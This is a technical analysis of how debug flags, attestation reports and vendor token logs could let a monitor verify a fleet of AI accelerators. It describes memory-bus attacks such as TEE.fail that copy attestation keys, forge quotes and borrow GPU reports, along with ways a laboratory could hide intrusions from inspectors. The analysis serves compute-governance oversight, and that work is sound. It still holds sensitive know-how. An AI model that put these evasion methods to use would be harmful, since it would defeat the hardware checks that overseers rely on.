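| Processors | third-generation Intel Xeon (SGX) | third-generation Intel Xeon (SGX), AMD (SEV-SNP) | fifth-generation Intel Xeon (SGX, TDX), AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | under $1,000 | under €50 | under $1,000 |
| Obtained | SGX attestation key | protected data, and the ability to alter it | Intel provisioning certification key; an application's signing keys on AMD |
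| Forgeries this allows | SGX quotes | SGX quotes, if the attacker uses it to take the key | SGX and TDX quotes |

In the TEE.fail attack on AMD's processors, Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This is serious for whoever runs the program, but they did not report taking the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. The NVIDIA result was different from AMD's. A news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) said that TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which is too broad a claim where attestation is concerned.

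Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. TEE.fail describes a version built to show that hobbyists could afford it, though the price hardly matters to a national laboratory. The attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which the machine's owner already has.

### What a copied key does to the flags

After a laboratory has used one of these attacks on a host and removed its equipment, a genuine report from the host shows every flag at the value it had before, and even a permanent debug record would be clear. Fitting the equipment presumably takes at least one shutdown, but a data centre can explain the shutdown as a memory repair.

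With the copied key, the laboratory could run an altered monitoring program on an unprotected virtual machine and sign a false quote containing the genuine program's measurement, a debug attribute of 0 and the monitor's nonce. If Intel added a lifecycle state or a record of past unlocks to its quotes, the laboratory could forge those fields too. The Gemini Lake keys that Ermolov reached through hardware debugging pose the same threat, but in that case the debug logic at least had a chance to detect the intrusion.

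Intel's certificate links the provisioning certification key to an identifier for one processor, so, as Sakurai points out, a stolen key can be used to forge reports only from the machine it came from. A laboratory that wanted to falsify reports from 1,000 hosts would have to extract 1,000 keys, although it could reuse the equipment. The keys also change with each security update, so a verifier that requires the newest security level will eventually reject an old stolen key. But the update does not fix the memory encryption, so the laboratory can extract the new key in the same way.

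### What TEE.fail showed for NVIDIA GPUs

Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, alongside forged TDX evidence. They did not report extracting a key from a GPU or altering a GPU's report. They tested the attack on Dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX virtual machines. Two applications built on Dstack, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no hardware protection.

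In that evidence, the TDX quote contained false statements about a processor, while the GPU report was true but described a GPU in another machine. TEE.fail did not compromise the GPU's own attestation key, so anything the report implied about the debug status of the GPU that signed it would have been as reliable as before.

A monitor with a list of the owner's GPUs and their unique identifiers could detect the simplest version of this trick, in which one GPU answers for two on the list. But an otherwise idle GPU on the list could answer every request while an unlisted one did the training.

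A listed GPU could also do the work itself while attached to a host that is falsely presented as protected. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads on clusters, describes the CPU as the trust anchor for attestation when a GPU runs in NVIDIA's confidential mode. If the laboratory has the CPU's key, it can alter the program on the host that counts the GPU's work, even when the GPU's own report is fully accurate.

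### Binding the two reports together

Several designs from 2026 have the verifier check both reports. C8s includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for the whole machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the GPU also does not release the keys for its encrypted session with the host until the attestation chain passes validation.

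Two reports can prove that they come from the same machine only if each contains a value that ties it to the other. Checking both at the same time is not enough. For example, the GPU could sign a hash of the session key it shares with the virtual machine, and the virtual machine could put the same hash in its TDX quote. An unaltered virtual machine would then not produce a quote that matches the report of a GPU it was not connected to.

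This binding would stop an owner from combining a genuine TDX quote with a borrowed GPU report, but not if the owner had copied the CPU's key, because the owner could then forge a quote containing whatever hash the GPU had signed. The binding is only as secure as the weaker of the two keys, which on current Intel servers is probably the CPU's. A monitor interested in the accelerator should therefore get as much as it can from the accelerator's own signed evidence, and treat the host's quote as supporting evidence at best.

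### The vendors' replies and newer memory protection

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the new attack works on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the company's threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position for SEV-SNP and says that AMD plans no mitigations.

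Both companies designed these protections for data centres whose operator keeps intruders away from the hardware. Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use the technology to avoid having to trust the operator. A monitor wants it for the same reason.

The attacks exploit memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. Intel dropped this variation on servers so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors.

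Some Intel processors have a stronger mode that adds an integrity check to each small block of memory. Intel (2026), in a technical paper on memory protection, compares it with the ordinary mode. Against physical attacks, the two offer:

| Protection | Ordinary mode | Mode with integrity check |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | partial | partial |
| Detecting altered data | no | partial |
| Detecting old data put back | no | no |

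"Partial" secrecy means that the encryption protects only against someone who sees the encrypted data once, but a laboratory that owns the server can observe it repeatedly. Intel suggests that programmers mix fresh random values into sensitive data each time they write it, which uses extra memory. This might protect a particular key in carefully written software, but a monitor would have to trust that the software handling the attestation keys did this everywhere it was needed.

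### Revoking and replacing a stolen key

TEE.fail also set up a bot that produced fake attestations on request, signed with a genuine Intel key. In November 2025, Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject these attestations, and told verifiers to fetch a list issued after 9 November. A verifier using an older stored copy would still accept them. The sample verification tool that came with the bot had such a copy, which is a good reason for a monitor to fetch revocation lists directly from Intel and never accept them from the machine's owner.

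Revocation worked here because the researchers had announced the theft. A laboratory that wanted to deceive a monitor would keep the theft secret, and Intel would have no reason to revoke anything.

Somebody could also copy a processor's key months or years before the current owner installs the processor, and use the key later, as Elod points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum. This is a particular worry with second-hand parts. One remedy is an SGX Factory Reset, which the buyer can run after delivery to give the machine a new platform identity. Verifiers also need to stop accepting the old identity, because the reset doesn't affect copies of the key held elsewhere.

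Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose a way to do this. A POE is a signed statement that a machine with a particular platform identity belongs to a named owner. A factory reset changes the identity, so old POEs no longer match, and a verifier that requires a current POE will reject quotes under the old identity. Intel has released a first tool for extracting the identities. TEE Anchor does much the same with ordinary certificates. It works across Intel, AMD and Arm systems and adds only a few milliseconds to each check.

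Both schemes are meant to show that a trustworthy party holds the machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, so a monitor could not learn from an owner's signature on its own hardware what the owner's engineers had done to that hardware.

The POE format could still be useful because it lets somebody other than the owner sign. A monitor could inspect a server, watch the factory reset, seal the case and then issue the endorsement itself. Bronk and colleagues provide no way to revoke a single endorsement within the format, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. A monitor would want a much shorter period, ending when the next inspection of the seal is due. Proof of Cloud, a registry set up by several blockchain projects, already uses human witnesses to confirm who controls particular machines. However, its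 checks on each processor are laborious, and its planned continuous monitoring does not exist yet.

Blockchain networks have mostly reacted by restricting who can join, instead of admitting anyone with a valid quote. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, every network that published a response either already had such controls or added them.

### Accelerators with memory inside the package

The same attacks probably would not work on a large AI accelerator. The servers had removable memory modules, so the memory bus was accessible on the motherboard. An H100's main memory is stacked inside the same package as the processor. A laboratory would have to open the package to reach the connections between them, which Gu and colleagues consider very likely to ruin the chip. Accelerators with memory chips soldered onto the board around them would be easier to attack than an H100, but harder than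 a server with socketed memory.

Packaging protects the H100's memory more than encryption does. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the H100 leaves its in-package memory unencrypted and that the Blackwell-generation B100 adds encryption. C8s describes GPU memory encryption as a general feature of NVIDIA's confidential mode, so the sources conflict about the H100. If *Confidential LLM Inference* is right, someone who managed to reach an H100's memory connections could read the data directly.

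The location of the accelerator's attestation key is probably even more important. TEE.fail obtained Intel's key because the key passed through main memory. A design like Caliptra keeps its keys in a vault inside the root of trust. They never travel over the memory bus, so access to the bus should not expose them. NVIDIA has not published enough about its GPUs to show whether their attestation keys ever leave the processor that uses them. A monitor should ask, since the answer would show whether the keys can be taken this way at all.

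A key kept off the memory bus can still be stolen in other ways. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. They first got their own code running on the security processor inside the chip, then exploited weak access controls on its fuses. Anyone with that seed should be able to derive the chip's attestation keys. Again, the attack used no debug port that a flag could have reported.

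## Using debug flags to monitor a fleet of AI accelerators

A monitor responsible for thousands of accelerators can learn more from debug flags than a verifier that checks one chip, because it can compare each chip with others of the same model and check the flags against records the owner does not control, especially the vendor's list of debug tokens. Most raised flags in a large fleet will have ordinary explanations. A laboratory that has opened a chip has the best chance of hiding it among those cases or among chips that have broken.

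### What the governance proposals ask for

Proposals to govern AI through hardware mostly would require more than a debug flag. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that would sign certificates about their own work, for example that a certain model came from certain code and data. It also considers tamper-proof AI chips that refuse to run prohibited work. This restriction would apply even in an undeclared cluster, which an owner might have and certificates would not reveal. Debug flags would not reveal it either, because an undeclared chip sends no reports to anyone.

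The difficulty is making a chip tamper-proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says the technical challenges are major and cites two 2024 reports on them from American research organisations, one by Kulp and colleagues at RAND and one by Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) develops an idea of David Dalrymple's for getting around this. Each AI chip would have a tamper-proof enclosure and a "guarantee processor", which checks claims about how the chip is used, such as the total computation that went into a model. The enclosure matters most here because it would hinder attacks that no debug flag covers, such as attaching equipment to a memory bus or reading fuses with an instrument. The flags would still be useful, because engineers would presumably need to debug and repair the guarantee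 processor, and a monitor would have to ask the same questions about its debug port.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers monitored chips, whose users may be the attackers. It argues that anti-tamper measures may need to be unusually reliable, because covertly evading the rules could bring large economic or military advantages. It recommends formal verification of the software and routine audits against standards modelled on FIPS, the US government's certification scheme. An audit of a design cannot show what happened to a particular chip, but it could answer questions that vendors' public documents leave open, such as whether a count of debug tokens survives a power cycle.

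### What US law would require

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling. It was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed had just agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century.

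Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of the text to the House in June. It would require exported data-centre AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that lets the Commerce Department check whether somebody has illegally diverted them. The department could accept any of these:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations by a reliable company that it can account for every chip
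- location checks in which a chip answers messages from a trusted server
- another mechanism that gives significant confidence

"Attestation" here means a company's statement, not a report signed by a chip. The company must certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their disposal and any repairs it carries out or directly supervises. This is the most useful condition in the text for a monitor worried that chips will be opened in a laboratory, but it applies only to companies that choose this option and does not require them to carry out or supervise every repair.

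The text of the Chip Security Act does not mention debug ports, lifecycle states or debug tokens. An owner could open an accelerator at its approved address and still pass a location check. The rules might require companies to report evidence of tampering, but the wording has weakened. In the version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the final rule "includes" such a requirement, whereas in Huizenga's version it "may include" one.

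Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the inspections are periodic and need not be random, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. This objection is even stronger for laboratory work than for smuggling, because a single accelerator on a bench is much easier to move than a cluster. The Commerce Department is also allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every covered chip's location and user. Without that record, a monitor could not tell which chips had stopped reporting.

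Huizenga's text also exempts chips inside the United States, network switch chips and ordinary server processors, including the kind whose attestation keys researchers copied in 2025. The text cannot be read as directing the department to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. That limit covers location only, so it would not by itself rule out a fuse that permanently records debugging. At a later stage, the department must study ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale, and it may then require stronger mechanisms.

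The chip industry has expressed different views in public and in private about whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled NVIDIA's representatives telling him, though not in writing, that of course they could track the chips.

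### What NVIDIA's fleet software offers

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service already does part of this monitoring, collecting data from GPUs through a program on each host. NVIDIA presented the service as optional in December 2025. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the company made it compulsory on 30 November 2026 for non-US "neoclouds", which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs.

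The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to judge whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that returns in two milliseconds came from no more than about 200 kilometres away. But the delay only locates whatever holds the key that signs the reply. If a laboratory had copied a GPU's key, an ordinary computer at the approved site could answer while the GPU was somewhere else.

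The attestation feature is more relevant to debug status. NVIDIA describes a check that runs daily or when the user requests it. The program on the host collects the GPU's signed measurements and sends them to NVIDIA's verification service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper, even though the H100 can produce attestation reports.

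A monitor would need the signed measurements themselves, because a bare fail does not distinguish open debugging from the wrong firmware. It would also need to receive the results directly from NVIDIA, because they go to the owner's dashboard. A daily check could still miss a short debugging session. If a laboratory opened a GPU after Monday's check and restarted it before Tuesday's, Tuesday's check would probably pass, because NVIDIA has not documented any record in its GPUs that survives a restart.

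### Innocent reasons for a raised flag

Suppose a monitor does receive usable flags from every accelerator. It then needs to know how an honest owner's chips could raise them.

| Cause | What the verifier sees | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | A permanent debug record or a higher count of unlocks, usually after a gap in reporting | A repair order, and a debug token issued for that chip |
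| Diagnosis in the data centre | Debugging open now, or since the last reset | A support case, and a debug token issued for that chip |
| Development part | Open debug fuses or a non-production certificate, from the first report onwards | The vendor's list of development parts |
| Wrong or late reference values | The same mismatch on many chips at once | A corrected reference file |

An owner who sends back a faulty accelerator for repair often receives a different one, with a different identity and a clean record. The monitor then finds that a listed chip has stopped reporting and an unlisted one has started, and it needs the vendor's paperwork to connect them.

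Wrong reference values could cause far more alarms than all the other causes. If a vendor released new firmware to 10,000 accelerators and published the reference values a day late, all 10,000 would fail that day. These errors are easy to recognise because they affect every chip with the same firmware in the same way. The false alarm at measurement 9 on Google Cloud was harder to interpret because only GPUs in rebooted machines failed.

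A laboratory could open a chip during the week of a firmware update, when the monitor expects mismatches and may be ignoring them. To guard against this, the monitor can compare the chips with each other until the correct reference values arrive. If 9,999 accelerators report one new value and one reports another, the odd one needs an explanation whatever the reference file contains. This works only for measurements that should be identical on every chip of the same model. If a fuse hash includes a serial number, the monitor would have to compare it with the same chip's earlier reports.

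### The vendor's log of debug tokens

The flag's weakness as evidence is that the laboratory has the chip and might alter the flag. If every debug unlock needs a token signed by the vendor, the vendor can log each unlock with the chip's identity, the date, the requester and the reason. Altering the flag would not change this log, because the vendor keeps it in its own files.

The log is most useful when the chip keeps a permanent count of its unlocks, because the two numbers can then disagree:

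| Unlocks counted by the chip | Tokens in the vendor's log | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | An authorised session, which a service record should explain |
| 1 | 0 | Somebody signed a token without logging it, or the chip accepted a token it should have refused |
| 0 | 1 | Nobody used the token, or the chip's count or report is false |
| 0 | 0 | No unlock, or an intrusion that used no token |

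An unlock with no logged token is the most alarming case. It suggests a stolen signing key, a dishonest employee or a flaw in the chip's token check, any of which could affect every accelerator of that model.

How closely the logged tokens match sessions depends on the unlocking scheme. Caliptra requires a new signature for every session, so the log should have one entry per session. A reusable certificate would appear in the log once, however many times someone used it. A wildcard certificate, which Texas Instruments permits on some boards, is worse because one entry could account for an unlock on any chip that accepts it.

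The vendor's log can also be incomplete. A government might order the vendor to issue a token without logging it, or an employee might delete an entry. The vendor could make deletions detectable by sending the monitor each entry as it is made, with a hash of all the previous entries. A stricter design would have the chip reject any token that came without proof that the monitor had logged it. Major web browsers already apply a similar rule to website certificates. For accelerators, this would give the monitor a veto over repairs, which owners and vendors might well resist.

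None of these measures helps against an intrusion that needs no token. Researchers have misread the RP2350's fuses, copied keys from memory buses and extracted the secret from AMD's security processor. These attacks would not have appeared in the log.

### Fifty repairs and one intrusion

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the records add. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 accelerators has 50 legitimate debug sessions and one illicit session in a year, each on a different chip. Assume that every chip keeps a perfect permanent debug record and that the illicit session has no service record.

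At the end of the year 51 chips have new flags. If the monitor knows nothing else, each has a 1 in 51 chance of being the illicit one, or about 2%. Matching the flags to service records removes the explained ones:

| Legitimate sessions with a service record | Flags left unexplained | Chance that each is illicit |
|---|---|---|
| Not checked | 51 | 2% |
| 40 of 50 | 11 | 9% |
| 48 of 50 | 3 | 33% |
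| 50 of 50 | 1 | 100% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the last ten records, which raise the chance by 91 percentage points, compared with seven for the first 40. A monitor would therefore gain more by making engineers complete all the records than by slightly improving a flag that is already good.

In practice the monitor does not know whether there was an intrusion. If this fleet has one intrusion every ten years, and two legitimate sessions a year lack a record, then ten years will produce 20 unexplained flags from legitimate sessions and one from an intrusion. Each unexplained flag therefore has about a 5% chance of having come from an intrusion, which is enough to justify questions and an inspection but hardly enough for an accusation.

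The assumption about service records is also generous, because if the owner writes them, a laboratory can write one for its own session. A record should count only if somebody outside the owner's control confirms it, such as the vendor's engineer who did the work. Even then, a laboratory might arrange a real fault and repair, and do more than the repair required.

A one-bit record also becomes less useful over time. At 50 repairs a year, each on a different chip, 250 of the original 10,000 chips will have a permanent flag after five years if they all stay in service. If a laboratory opened one of those 250, the verifier would see no change, whereas a counter in place of the flag would go from one to two. The monitor could also replace the flagged chips, but that would mean giving up 2.5% of the fleet.

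A year without unexplained flags is harder to interpret because the conclusion depends on what share of illicit sessions the chips would record, and nobody has published that figure for any accelerator. Suppose the monitor initially sees a 10% chance that somebody opened a chip, and every legitimate flag has an explanation. If the chips would record 90% of illicit sessions, the estimate should fall to about 1% (0.01 ÷ 0.91). If they would record only 10%, it should fall only to about 9% (0.09 ÷ 0.99).

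### Chips that never report again

Debug flags can miss an accelerator that a laboratory has taken apart, because the chip may never send another report. If 5% of the fleet's 10,000 accelerators fail each year, 500 will stop reporting for ordinary reasons. One dismantled chip brings the total to 501, and each has a 0.2% chance of being the dismantled one.

The 5% is an assumption, but published data suggest it is not far off. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 unexpected interruptions and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. If each of the 220 interruptions involved a different GPU, about 1.3% of the GPUs had a fault in 54 days. That is a rate of about 9% a year, or 900 GPUs a year in a fleet of 10,000.

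Meta counted interruptions to a training run, and some of those GPUs presumably returned to service after a restart, so the permanent failure rate should be lower than 9%, perhaps much lower. The data also come from one young cluster under heavy load. For a monitor, though, the difference between 2% and 9% matters little. In a fleet of 10,000 chips, a dismantled one would be almost as hard to find among 200 that stop reporting each year as among 900.

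The remedy is to require owners to hand over every failed accelerator. Suppose 500 accelerators fail, honest owners lose 1% of them, and the laboratory keeps the one it opened. Six chips are then missing, five of them for innocent reasons, so each has a 17% chance of being the opened one. If owners lost 5%, 26 chips would be missing and the chance would fall to 4%. Warranties help because an owner who wants a free replacement for an expensive accelerator already has a reason to send the old one back. After the warranty expires, the monitor would have to give owners another reason, such as a fee for each missing chip or a limit on replacements.

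The laboratory could also return what is left of its chip, so someone has to inspect returned chips.

An inspector needs to confirm that a failed accelerator is the same one that was delivered. The accelerator may still have a working root of trust, especially if the fault is in its memory, and can then prove its identity by signing a fresh nonce on the inspector's bench. If it is completely dead, the inspector would have to compare it with photographs or X-ray images taken before delivery. Markings on the package are not enough, because a laboratory could move them to another chip.

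The inspector should also check whether anyone has opened the package. The inspection has to happen before the vendor investigates the failure, because the vendor's engineers may open the package. An owner who prefers to destroy failed hardware to protect data or designs could do so in front of the inspector after these checks. The monitor should then revoke the chip's identity so that nobody can use a copied key to impersonate it.

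A laboratory with a copied key would have no reason to report its chip as failed. It could take the accelerator offline, extract the key, and have a computer send reports in its place. The only sign would be a gap in the reports during the extraction. IOActive estimated that the work would take one to two days for each RP2350 after preparation. An accelerator would probably take longer, but a cautious monitor might require a physical check of any accelerator that has not reported for more than a day. At Meta's rate of faults, a fleet of 10,000 would need at most two or three such checks a day for failed GPUs, plus any for planned maintenance. These checks would be a full-time job for a resident inspector and impractical for one who visits twice a year.

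### What one sacrificed chip can reveal

A laboratory may need to destroy only one accelerator to learn something it can use on the rest. Chips of the same model have the same circuits and permanent start-up code, and often share a key that encrypts their fuses. With one chip, a laboratory can find where the secrets are stored, look for mistakes in the code and perhaps extract the shared key, as Ermolov did on Gemini Lake.

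Unique secrets in each chip limit what a laboratory can do after extracting one chip's identity. If extraction always destroys the chip, the laboratory loses an accelerator for each identity it extracts, along with the computing power it presumably wanted to hide.

Such an identity could let an unlisted accelerator take the dead one's place during an inspection, or receive a model that the developer releases only to attested hardware. Both uses require the laboratory to have an extra accelerator already. The identity cannot disguise the work of another listed accelerator, because that accelerator has to report under its own name.

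Unique secrets give much less protection if the laboratory learns from the sacrificed chip a method that leaves other chips working. For example, a flaw in the start-up code might let the laboratory run altered firmware on every accelerator it owns. Each accelerator would then sign false reports with its own genuine key, and the laboratory would not need to know any of the keys. The memory-bus attacks on Intel servers likewise left each server working.

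Random inspection is unlikely to catch the laboratory while it learns the method on a single accelerator, but has a good chance of catching it when it uses the method widely. Suppose inspectors examine 300 of the 10,000 accelerators and can always recognise one that has been altered. If only one has been altered, they have a 3% chance of finding it. If 100 have been altered, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because each accelerator examined has a 99% chance of being unaltered and 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Inspection only works this way if the method leaves a physical mark, and a method that works through software alone may not leave one.

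### Development parts

A laboratory might avoid the risk of opening a monitored accelerator by obtaining one that was never locked. Vendors make such parts for their own engineers and for partners who write firmware or design boards. NVIDIA has not published how many debug-enabled GPUs it makes or who has them.

On an unlocked chip, engineers could stop the processors, watch the closed firmware run and test an attack as often as they liked. No listed accelerator would raise a flag or stop reporting, and the vendor would issue no token. Once the attack was reliable, their first attempt on a production chip would have a good chance of success.

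How much a laboratory can learn about production accelerators from a development part depends on how much the two share. A well-designed development part has its own certificates, so it cannot pass as a production accelerator, and its own device secret, which reveals nothing about any other chip's. The key that encrypts the fuses should also differ. Caliptra has a separate debug version of this key, but both versions are built into the same circuits, and a laboratory that dismantled the part might find either. If both kinds of chip run the same start-up code, any flaw in that code affects both.

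A monitor can't detect any of this from reports, so it has to rely on the vendor's stock records. The vendor could list every unlocked part and its holder, count the parts regularly, and require holders to return them or destroy them in front of a witness when a project ends. Huizenga's text has no separate rule for development parts. Its optional register of chips abroad could include them, but it wouldn't cover a part that stayed in the United States, even if the holder later lost track of it.
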